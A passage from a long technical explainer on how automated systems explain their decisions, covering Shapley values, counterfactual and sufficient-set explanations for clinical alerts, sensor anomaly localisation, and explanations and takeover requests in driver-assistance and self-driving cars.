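Those methods produce attributions, and the best-known attributions are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payment among the players of a game. For a monitor, the inputs are the players and the score is the payment. An engineer sets every input to a replacement value, such as zero or the average, then switches the inputs to their observed values one at a time and notes how much each switch changes the score. The change depends on which inputs have already switched, so the engineer repeats this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its average change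 over all the orders. In symbols, for *n* inputs,

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* have their observed values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

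Fernández-Loría and colleagues use an example with three inputs, each either 1 or 0:

score = A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

The inputs have no meaning in the paper. Suppose that A1 is fast breathing, A2 is low blood pressure and A3 is an age over 80. Each sign then adds one point. Age adds nothing alone, but it adds ten points for each sign present. A patient with all three scores 22. With zero as the replacement value, the changes are:

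| Order of switching | Breathing (A1) | Pressure (A2) | Age (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A1, A3, A2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A2, A1, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A3, A1, A2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A3, A2, A1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **6** | **6** | **10** |

The three values add up to the score of 22, and age has the largest.

The number of combinations of observed and replaced values grows from eight with three inputs to more than a million with twenty, so SHAP, the most widely used software for this purpose, estimates Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, proves that only Shapley values meet all three of its requirements. The shares must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall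 when the model changes so that the input contributes more. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the proof applies only after someone has decided how to score an incomplete set of inputs, and that decision affects the result.

LIME, a slightly older method, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. LIME therefore relies on the kind of imitation that Rudin criticised, although the imitation only has to be accurate for cases similar to the one being explained.

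### The largest share can be irrelevant

Suppose the monitor in the example alerts at a score of 1 or more. A message based on the attributions would read "Main reason: age over 80 (10 of 22 points)", even though age, the input with the largest attribution, never changes the decision. A younger patient with the same two signs scores 2 and also triggers the alert, though a nurse reading the message might conclude otherwise. If one sign is missing, the other is enough by itself, and with neither sign the score is 0 at any age.

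An obvious remedy is to compute the Shapley values on the decision instead, counting an alert as 1 and silence as 0. Breathing and blood pressure then get 0.5 each and age gets 0, which is an improvement. But now take a monitor with a different score:

score = A1·A2

The first monitor alerts if *either* sign is present, and this one only if *both* are. Its attributions are also 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Credit goes to the sign that turns the alert on, which is the first to switch in the either-sign monitor and the last in the both-signs monitor. Each sign switches before the other in half of the orders, so the averages are identical. The difference matters to a nurse because correcting the patient's blood pressure would end the alert in the both-signs monitor but not in the either-sign monitor.

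SHAP can give two inputs the same weights whether changing either one would reverse a decision or both would have to change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found this with a model of loan defaults built from about 72,000 real loans on the American site Lending Club. They simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered changing only the loan amount and the income. Changing either one alone to the average would have been enough for approval, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. When they lowered the limit to 20.5%, the applicant would have needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each a weight of 0.5.

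An input can have an attribution of zero and still matter to the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a score, A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3, for which removing any one of the three inputs stops the alert. Adding A3 turns the alert on in two of the six possible orders of adding the inputs and off in two others, so its average attribution is 0. Real models can behave similarly. In a system that chose households for a charity's mailing, the average size of past gifts had a negative attribution in the model that predicted the donation, but it appeared in every explanation of why the system had chosen one particular household.

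### Which changes would have prevented the alert?

Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations for decisions like these. Let *I* be the case, *C* the whole system including its threshold, and *c* the decision it made. Let *I*′(*E*) be the same case after the inputs in a set *E* have been given replacement values. Then *E* is a counterfactual explanation if

*C*(*I*′(*E*)) ≠ *c*, and

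*C*(*I*′(*E*′)) = *c* for every proper subset *E*′ of *E*

A set of inputs is "smallest" if changing all of them flips the decision but changing only some of them does not. A set of three inputs can therefore qualify even if changing one input outside the set would also flip the decision.

To find such sets, their algorithm keeps a list of candidates:

1. Put the empty set, in which no input has been replaced, on the list.
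2. Take the set with the lowest score off the list, and run the system with those inputs replaced.
3. If the alert still fires, extend the set by each of the remaining inputs in turn. Score these larger sets and add them to the list, leaving out any that contain an explanation already found.
4. If the alert doesn't fire, test every subset and save the smallest one that also prevents the alert.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the list is empty or after 30 rounds.

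On the either-sign monitor, the algorithm tries replacing age first because that lowers the score from 22 to 2, while replacing either sign lowers it only to 11. The alert stays on. It also stays on when the algorithm replaces age and one of the signs, which lowers the score to 1. In the fourth round, the algorithm replaces all three inputs and the alert stops. Step 4 then finds that replacing breathing and blood pressure is enough to stop the alert, so it saves {A1, A2} as the explanation and leaves out age, which would otherwise have been in the message again.

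The search reruns the monitor itself, so it doesn't need an imitation of the monitor, and it works just as well when the system combines several models. But it is a shortcut, and 30 rounds may be too few to find every explanation when there are many inputs.

A designer can also assign a penalty to changing each input, so that the search prioritizes sets of inputs that lower the score most per unit of penalty. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a warning to a man at high risk of a heart attack. It may be true that the system wouldn't have warned a woman, but he can't act on that. With an infinite penalty on changing his sex, the search would look for changes in his daily habits instead.

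### Which inputs were enough?

A learned model's alert also has sufficient sets, like the leaves of a proof tree. Logicians call such a set an abductive explanation. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) defines it as a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the classification, whatever values the other inputs take.

In the either-sign monitor, fast breathing alone guarantees a score of at least 1, and so does low blood pressure. In the both-signs monitor, neither sign is enough alone. The sets that the attributions couldn't distinguish are now exactly reversed:

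| | Either-sign monitor | Both-signs monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 | A1·A2 |
| Shapley values of the score | 6, 6, 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley values of the decision | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Counterfactual explanations | {A1, A2} | {A1} and {A2} |
| Sufficient sets | {A1} and {A2} | {A1, A2} |

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) sets out the general law behind this reversal. To guarantee the alert, a set of inputs must block every way of preventing it, so it must share at least one input with every counterfactual set. The sufficient sets are the minimal sets that do this, and the counterfactual sets are the minimal sets that share at least one input with every sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that, as a result, an input belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some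 counterfactual set. In both monitors, age belongs to no set of either kind.

A guarantee about every possible case is hard to compute for a complicated model. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that finding one sufficient set of inputs is practical for some models, including decision trees and models in which each input can push the result in only one direction. It also reports that neural networks have run into practical limits.

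Anchors are a looser version that works with any model. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines an anchor as a set of constraints on the inputs, such as "education: high school or less", and its precision as the share of cases meeting those constraints that get the same result from the model. Software estimates the precision by sampling and searches for a short anchor that reaches a target precision. The estimate can be too high. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) reports that, with a target of 0.95 on images of handwritten digits, the anchors found had much lower precision and took 454 seconds each on average. The search should be faster on a hospital record, which has far fewer inputs than an image, but a message such as "these two readings were enough" would still need a separate check.

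### What should replace an input?

All these methods depend on the value that replaces an input. A yes-or-no input has only one alternative, but a potassium level has many. Replacing it with the average for all patients, the average for kidney patients or the patient's own level last week can produce three different explanations.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how much an explanation can depend on the replacement values. One applicant had asked Lending Club for $28,000, which was $16,122 more than average, and had an income $9,065 below average. When the researchers used averages as replacements, they found six explanations for the refusal, including the size of the loan alone. They then replaced each value with what a model predicted for similar applicants whom the system would have approved. The loan was only $123 more than predicted, while the income was $32,568 less, and the low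 income was the only explanation left.

Both answers are correct. Comparing a case with the average helps a reader who wants to know how it differs from the rest, while comparing it with similar cases helps someone who already knows what is normal for the group. A dialysis nurse learns little from "creatinine above average", because nearly all of her patients have above-average creatinine. A message should therefore specify which comparison it uses.

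The choice of replacement value also affects how sufficient and counterfactual sets relate. The logicians' definitions let a changed input take any possible value, while Fernández-Loría and colleagues fix one replacement in advance. The two approaches can disagree for numerical inputs. For example, replacing a potassium level with the average might leave an alert on, while replacing it with some other value would turn the alert off.

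### Inputs that move together

Replacing one input at a time can create cases that couldn't exist. All the loans in the Lending Club data ran for three years at 13% interest, so the loan amount determined the monthly instalment. But the explanation "the loan was too large" was based on lowering the amount without changing the instalment. The same applicant's credit score entered the model as two inputs, the top and bottom of one band, and two of the six explanations were based on changing only one of them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest ruling out such combinations by hand, for instance by never changing the sex of a patient who is recorded as pregnant.

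Correlated inputs can direct attention to the wrong machine part when an anomaly detector raises an alert. Engineers train these detectors on records of normal operation, and they raise an alert when new readings look unlikely. To find the faulty sensor, some researchers have proposed picking out sensors with high Shapley values. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, tested this in a simulation with two sensors whose readings had a correlation of 0.8. They added an error to the second sensor only. As the error grew, the probability that the test flagged the first sensor, which was working correctly, approached one.

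With two sensors, half of the first sensor's Shapley value measures how unlikely its reading is by itself, and the other half measures how unlikely it is given the second sensor's reading. If the second sensor reads 10 units too high, the correlation implies that the first should read about 8 units above normal. The first sensor's correct reading near zero then looks very unlikely, which raises its Shapley value. A simpler test, which scored each sensor without the other, did not have this problem.

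The result does not hold for every detector. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026) compares how well the Shapley test and the simpler test recognise a fault in the first sensor, using detectors that use a description of the anomaly as well as of normal readings. When the correlation was strong enough, the Shapley test was better if the two sensors' readings normally rose and fell together, and worse if one normally rose as the other fell. When the sensors were independent, the two tests were identical, so the extra computation for the Shapley values brought no benefit. Both papers analyse correlation only for two sensors and idealised detectors, so they show that the method can fail but not how often it fails in a factory.

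A counterfactual can present the same kind of fault more clearly. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes an industrial alarm involving two signals that normally move together. The explanation plots the flat line recorded for signal 7 next to a version of the signal that would not have triggered the alarm. The mismatch alone shows only that the two signals disagree, but to an engineer who knows the machine, the flat line suggests that the sensor for signal 7 is broken.

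### Several correct answers

The applicant with six explanations was not unusual, and another had fifteen. SHAP ranked the same inputs highest for both, but the only explanation they shared was the size of the loan.

A monitor that shows only one of several possible explanations may choose it arbitrarily. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the official software picks an anchor at random when several meet the target. Two doctors who open the same alert could then see different reasons for it. Using costs, as in the heart-attack example, makes the choice repeatable and lets a person control it.

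Attributions avoid the choice in principle, because there is only one set of exact Shapley values once the replacement values are fixed. Estimating them by sampling, however, can give different results each time. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP five times on the decision to show one Facebook user an advertisement for people over 50. The user had liked 64 pages, and only Paul McCartney's was among the top three in all five runs. The top-three lists agreed once the researchers took eight times as many samples, which raised the time per run from 3 seconds to 21. Their own search found five counterfactual explanations, each a single page, in a tenth of a second.

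Two features of this test favour the counterfactuals. The model put the user's probability of being over 50 at 42%, just above the 41.1% limit, so removing almost any relevant page was enough to bring it below the limit. A case far above the limit would require removing larger sets of pages. The researchers also used SHAP to explain the yes-or-no decision. Their model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. For the sum, each input's exact Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its observed and replacement values, so no sampling is needed.

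### When attributions are the better choice

The same shortcut applies to any score that is a weighted sum, including many bedside risk scores. Hospitals also commonly use models built from many decision trees, and fast exact methods exist for these too. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that an older method for such models could lower an input's share after the model was changed to depend on it more, which cannot happen with Shapley values.

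Attributions also show how much each input influenced the score, which a set of inputs does not. "Breathing rate and blood pressure" is a complete counterfactual explanation even if one of them accounts for nearly all of the risk. Some monitors also have no decision to explain. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* treats its model mainly as a continuous score for deciding which patients to look at first. A doctor comparing two patients at 0.40 and 0.45, both below the threshold, can use the attributions but not a list of changes that would prevent an alert, since neither patient triggered one.

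People can still read too much into the numbers. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes plotting an input's attribution for the current patient alongside its attributions for similar patients. If the points form a clear line, the doctor can see roughly how the input affects the prediction. In one of the paper's medical examples, the points are so scattered that the attribution can't be related to the model's behaviour at all, and the explanation card includes a warning about this for the doctor.

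### Explaining a rise in risk

A hospital's early-warning model updates its score whenever new measurements arrive, and the doctor usually wants to know what has changed. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 40% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is good news for a patient who was at 70% and very bad news for one who was at 10%. A standard attribution explains the 40% the same way for both patients.

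DeltaSHAP instead divides the change in risk among the inputs that staff have just measured. It runs the model with and without the latest measurements to find the change, then calculates Shapley values for those inputs only, replacing any missing value with the last one recorded. The Shapley values can be positive or negative and add up to the change in risk. In tests on two sets of intensive-care records, DeltaSHAP was up to 62% better than earlier methods at identifying influential measurements and took 33% less time, although Kim and colleagues designed the quality measures themselves.

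*Delta-XAI*, a 2026 paper from the same group, adapted 14 existing methods to explain changes in risk. It found that Integrated Gradients, an attribution technique from 2017, could outperform more recent ones, so the best method for this task is evidently not settled.

Explaining only the latest change in a score identifies the trigger but can miss earlier changes that contributed to the alert. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and a patient's score climbs from 0.30 to 0.79 overnight, then reaches 0.81 at noon after a slightly raised temperature reading. An explanation of the last step would cite the temperature, which accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.51 increase. The doctor would also need to know what raised the score overnight. A better message would explain the change since someone last reviewed the patient, which may be several scores earlier.

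Another approach is to build the breakdown into the model. *SepsisLens* (2026) describes a sepsis model that computes separate parts for individual organs and measurements on the way to its score, so it needs no attribution method afterwards. But the parts can be unreliable even when the overall score is accurate, and a hospital that tests only the sepsis alerts would miss the problem. When the researchers removed the training signal for individual organs, the AUROC for sepsis barely changed (0.940, against 0.939 with the signal), while the average AUROC for the organs fell from 0.940 to 0.567, close to guessing.

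Some image anomaly detectors now report something close to a written condition. The detector in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) can name the kind of object that is wrong and give its observed and normal counts. It also classifies each anomaly as a broken logical rule, such as a wrong count, or as physical damage. This classification was correct for 73.8% of anomalies on average, so a technician relying on it would start with the wrong kind of fault about a quarter of the time.

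### What moved the model and what is harming the patient

Even a perfect explanation of the score describes only the model. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that their explanations identify what caused the system's decision, which may not cause anything outside the system. This difference matters in medicine because patients' records contain many signs of what staff already suspect.

The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, may be an example of this. According to *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), Kamran and colleagues found in 2024 that its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before staff had ordered a first blood culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluids, it was 0.47, no better than guessing. The model seems to rely partly on signs that doctors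 already suspect sepsis. If an alert gave "blood culture ordered" as its main reason, the explanation could be entirely faithful to the model and still give the doctor only information she already had.

In *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (2026), one of the model's strongest inputs was a diagnosis code for delirium itself, and the researchers conclude that the model is better at helping to detect delirium than at giving early warning of it. In *Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration*, the most influential input was how quickly a patient's treatment was departing from the usual sequence of care. That may be a useful warning sign, but it could mean either that the departure is harming the patient or that doctors are departing from the routine because the patient is already very ill.

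Misreading an explanation is most dangerous when the input is a treatment. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) found that one of the leading inputs to a model that predicts deterioration was whether the patient was receiving extra oxygen. If oxygen raises the score, then "no extra oxygen" is a valid counterfactual explanation, and taking off the patient's mask would stop the alert. No doctor would do that, but a doctor might well stop a less familiar drug that appeared in the same list. Designers can reduce the risk by giving changes to treatments a penalty large enough to rule them out in the search, and by listing treatments separately from the patient's measurements in the message.

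## Can a vehicle explain a warning or a sudden stop?

A car that brakes for an obstacle may be following a rule as short as the hospital's potassium rule. But a laboratory supplied the potassium value, while the car's software has to detect the obstacle from camera images or radar echoes. That detection is much harder to explain than the simple braking rule, and some recent driving systems have no such rule.

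### From sensor to brake

The following case is invented. A car drives through a town at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its emergency braking system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Detection. A neural network finds a region of the camera image that it classes as "car", with a confidence of 0.91.
2. Tracking. The software matches this region with regions in earlier images. Once it has found the object in enough images in a row, it accepts the object and estimates its position and speed. The object is stationary and 30 m ahead, so the gap is closing at 15 m/s.
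3. Prediction. The software projects both paths a few seconds ahead and finds that they meet.
4. Rule. The software computes the time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither speed changes, and brakes if the result is 2.5 seconds or less.

time to collision = 30 m ÷ 15 m/s = 2.0 s

A message in the style of the potassium alert would read: "Braked 17:42:08. Stationary car 30 m ahead, closing at 15 m/s. Time to collision 2.0 s. Limit 2.5 s." The driver can work out that the system would not have braked if the gap had been above 37.5 m (15 × 2.5) at the same closing speed, or if the closing speed had been below 12 m/s (30 ÷ 2.5) at the same distance.

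The message still leaves out the trigger. At a steady 15 m/s, the gap had already shrunk to 37.5 m half a second earlier, so the time to collision had been under the limit for that long without any braking. The last condition for braking was met at 17:42:08, when the tracking step had finally found the object in enough images. An engineer who wants the car to brake sooner would have to change the tracking, but couldn't learn that from the message.

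Now suppose the road was empty and the network had classed the shadow of a bridge as a car. The message could be identical. The arithmetic would be correct, and a gap above 37.5 m would still have kept the system from triggering, but there would have been no reason to stop. The explanation covers the fourth step but does not check the first three, just as Explanator2's proof checker does not check the recorded facts.

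### What can the car report about the object?

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) calls this kind of four-step design modular. It notes that engineers can easily trace an error to the module where it began, but that the error also passes to every later module and can grow on the way. A carmaker can choose among several kinds of report for the camera network itself.

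The simplest explanation is the list of detected objects, each with its class, position and confidence score. If the car also stores the camera image with a box drawn around each detection, anyone can see afterwards if it mistook a shadow for an object. The confidence score is less helpful. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of a real car only if engineers have checked that detections with that score are right about 91% of the time, and this may not hold in unfamiliar scenes. The list also omits anything the network missed, so a person can spot a missing pedestrian only by comparing the list with the road.

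Heat maps, which researchers also call saliency maps, are attributions drawn onto the image, with colours marking the parts that most influenced the network's output. A heat map of the false stop would highlight the shadow, which tells an engineer where to look. It wouldn't tell her what the network took the shadow for. A map centred on a woman with a bicycle can look the same whether the network classed her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle, and those classes lead to different predictions of where she will go next. (Whether a map reflects the network's real computation at all is a matter for separate tests.)

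Some researchers build networks whose inputs or intermediate values have names people can understand, such as "vehicle in lane" or "brake lights on". An engineer could then find that the network had labeled a shadow as brake lights, which identifies the fault more precisely than a bright patch on a heat map does. But people have to choose the names in advance. If an object fits none of them, the network still has to describe it using those names, and the result looks as orderly as a correct description.

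Finally, a model can generate a sentence, such as "Braking for the stopped car ahead". Drivers need no training to read it, but it is the hardest report to check. A model can write the same sentence whether or not there is a car ahead, and the sentence contains no position or image to compare with the road.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows which of these records can matter. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with an operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

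The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classed her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and with each switch it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along a lane, but not that she would cross. It did not compute that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

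A message about the final rule would have described the last 1.2 seconds correctly but missed the reason for the crash. A heat map for any single moment might well have highlighted the right spot, but the fault lay in how the class and predicted path changed from one moment to the next. The trace showed those changes because it recorded both at each moment. It didn't show why the delay existed, or why the design made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. For that, investigators needed to know how Uber had designed the system. Video from inside the car showed that the operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

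### Systems without a written condition

Atakishiyev and colleagues contrast the modular design with end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Engineers train the whole network towards the final result, which can improve performance. But the network need not compute a time to collision or compare it with a 2.5-second threshold. Its output may be a list of points where the car should be over the next few seconds, which are closer together when the car brakes. Nobody wrote a condition for braking, so the car has none to report. Engineers can calculate attributions for the inputs, but these have the same difficulties already described for risk scores.

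Some end-to-end models now also give a written reason. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, uses camera images and the car's recent motion to produce a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds, along with a short text such as "slow down for the red traffic light". The same network produces both, and nothing forces the path to agree with the text, so the text is not necessarily the condition that made the car slow down.

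In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked how often the text and path agree. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real drives and collected 150 pairs of text and path. They first assessed the text without looking at the path. They counted a text as reliable if the scene supported every fact it mentioned, the manoeuvre was safe, and the facts justified the manoeuvre.

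One hundred texts passed and 50 failed. Of those that failed, 43 contained a claim that the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Seven proposed something unsafe and six did not make sense, with some texts failing for two reasons. The model did best on what was plainly visible. Its texts were reliable in 40 of 52 cases about following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes, which requires judging the lane layout and whether there is a gap.

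The researchers then checked whether the planned path carried out the manoeuvre stated in each of the 100 reliable texts. In 26 cases it didn't. The text might describe a lane change while the path stayed in lane, or a complete stop while the path only slowed down. So the text was reliable and the path matched it in 74 of 150 cases, just under half. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the share on ordinary roads may be quite different. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone, although a second agreed on nearly all of the ten pairs they both labelled.

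A mismatch is a useful warning sign, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. So Yu and colleagues built monitors to detect mismatches automatically. The simplest translates the text and the path into a fixed set of labels and compares them, but it found only 9 of the 26 mismatches. The others give the text and the path to a second model, the judge, which scores how well they agree.

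The judges made many errors until they also received the position of the lane. In one case, the text read "nudge left" to avoid a rubbish bin on a road that bent to the right. The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. But because of the bend, its path ended 6.58 m to the right of where it had been pointing, which looks like a contradiction without the lane position. With lane positions included, the best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

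Used as a safety monitor, this version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Yu and colleagues compared it with a rule much like the one in the braking example, which fires if any other road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. That rule flagged four unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. An alert from the rule is easy to explain completely, but most of its alerts on these roads would have been false. The comparison is limited because there were only nine unsafe paths and the rule is far simpler than a production braking system.

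The larger obstacle is time, because Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. A judge based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the second most accurate, typically took 3.75 seconds per plan, so in the invented example it would have returned its verdict after the collision. (The researchers had no timings for Opus 5.5.) One judge that outputs probabilities and writes no text took about a tenth of a second, but it raised 22 false alarms and 23 correct ones. With the smallest judge, acting only when two plans in a row looked wrong raised the share of alarms that were correct from 0.58 to 0.88, but cut the share of mismatches found from 0.88 to 0.60.

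These monitors also assume that the text is sound, and in the study people had separated out the unsound third of the texts by hand. If the text describes a pedestrian who isn't there and the path includes braking for her, the text and the path still agree. Agreement also doesn't show that the text influenced the path. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which Alpamayo 1.5's text affected its driving, but the text of another model, ORION, did not.

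### How many seconds does a driver have?

Even a correct explanation helps during an event only if the driver has time to understand it and act. In the invented example, the car must brake at 3.75 m/s² to stop within 30 m, which is firm but not extreme. If it waits one second while the driver listens to a message, 15 m remain and it must brake at 7.5 m/s², close to the limit for most cars on a dry road. If it waits a second and a half, it can no longer stop in time. An explanation of emergency braking therefore has to come before or after the event.

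Drivers have more time to respond to a takeover request, in which the car asks them to resume driving. These requests matter most in Level 3 automation, where the driver may do something else until the car asks. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these requests. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times in records from four manufacturers' own vehicles were about 1.1 seconds, so simulator results may not apply on the road.

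Researchers often give drivers seven seconds between a request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Recommendations in the studies that Liang and colleagues compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. A minority of drivers take far longer to respond than the rest, so the average response time doesn't reflect the people at greatest risk. Much longer warnings don't solve this problem, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

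Within a seven-second limit, the average driver would begin to steer or brake before a four-second spoken explanation had finished. Starting to steer or brake is also a poor sign that the driver is ready. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car, which develop at different speeds. In Feng's example, a car asks its driver to pause a film and look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." He may have understood the scene, or he may only be complying, and the exchange has used some of the time he needed.

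### Before the event

*Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known early experiment on explaining automatic braking. Just before the car braked, some of the 64 people tested in a driving simulator heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, which the braking itself did not convey, and they drove better with it. They drove poorly when they heard only the action. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

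The car can give such a message only if it has detected the obstacle. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied what happens when it hasn't. They cite the Tempe crash as an example of a silent failure, in which the automation misses a danger and gives no alert. Their 48 participants rode in a simulated Level 2 car, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise throughout. In each of six events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, the automation failed and the driver had to notice.

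The researchers divided the drivers into four groups. One saw boxes projected onto the view of the road around every object the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. The third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. When the automation failed, the box around the danger was missing, or the green line ran straight through the danger. The displays continuously showed the results of the detection and planning steps so that drivers could find the error themselves. They did not explain an alert, because the car gave none. The danger, or a clue to it such as the parked vehicle, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds, which is long compared with the time a takeover request gives.

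Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation about 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display (the average rating was 5.2). They also rated it higher than drivers who saw the boxes and the planned path together, which suggests that the path interfered with the boxes. Showing the planned path raised trust by about 16 points, or 21 when combined with the boxes (the average rating was 46). That should worry designers, because these drivers had just watched the automation fail, and the path display could show the car heading for the danger.

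No display had a direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. Wang and colleagues report an indirect effect: the displays raised awareness, and greater awareness was associated with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian could well have rated her awareness higher because of that success, which would produce a similar statistical pattern. Only 12 drivers used each display. The paper is also inconsistent about darkness, with lower awareness at night in the results but higher awareness in the discussion.

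### During a takeover request

An alarm telling the driver to take over can be bare or carry information. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, compared such alarms in a simulator with 40 participants. The car drove itself in the middle lane until roadworks blocked the way, and the driver then had to brake and move into a safe lane. The bare request was a red circle or a buzz across the middle of the seat. A second version gave an instruction, with a green arrow pointing to the safer lane. A third gave information, with a picture of a car approaching from behind on the left or right. The seat also had vibration patterns for these two versions.

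Drivers reacted fastest to the bare alarm. Whatever the request contained, they reacted faster when it came by sight and touch together than by either alone. But when the car used both senses, the bare alarm also led to the most abrupt manoeuvres, and the picture of the approaching car led to the smoothest. A driver who gets only the alarm starts to move at once but must still find out which lane is free, while a driver who sees the picture starts a little later and already knows where the other car is. The better choice depends on how much time is left, so a car with two seconds left should probably sound the alarm, and one with seven has time to show the picture.

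Drivers in this experiment got information about the next lane. They weren't told why the automation had disengaged, though they could see the reason from the roadworks ahead. That may be the right priority, because "car approaching on your left" helps a driver choose a manoeuvre during the event, while "lane markings not detected" mostly doesn't.

The evidence for instructions is less settled. Chu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 24 people in which instructions produced slightly faster responses than information, and another with 21 people in which information was slightly faster, but neither difference was clear-cut. Their own study simulated hearing loss with earplugs and white noise, and the simulated loss had no significant overall effect. Drivers who have lived with hearing loss for years might respond differently.

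Asking drivers which message they like cannot replace such tests. Feng cites earlier work in which people rated the information in a takeover request more highly but showed no matching gain in measured awareness. She also notes that talking with the car can make drivers on a test track feel less sleepy, but that nobody has yet shown it helps them take over.

### After the event

Once the car is safe, the driver has time to take in a full sentence. For *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) had 40 people ride in a simulator that handed control back to them, and told one group the reasons afterwards. Those drivers felt they understood the system and its requests better than the group given no explanations, but the two groups' trust did not differ measurably. An explanation given after a takeover can't improve that takeover, so any benefit to driving would have to appear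 at the next one.

The car can also attach its records at this stage, such as the stored image of the bridge shadow, which no driver could study while braking. None of the experiments described here tested this, and the explanations they used were about real dangers or real limits of the automation. A driver who learns that her car stopped for a shadow may reasonably trust it less, which could make her safer.

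Passengers in fully automated cars have no driving to do, so the timing of an explanation affects their comfort more than their safety. In *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people wore a virtual-reality headset and rode in the front passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. On one set of rides, a voice explained every event immediately. On the other, it mentioned an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds to mention a longer journey time or a blocked drop-off point, and did not mention three events, including a pedestrian crossing in plain view.

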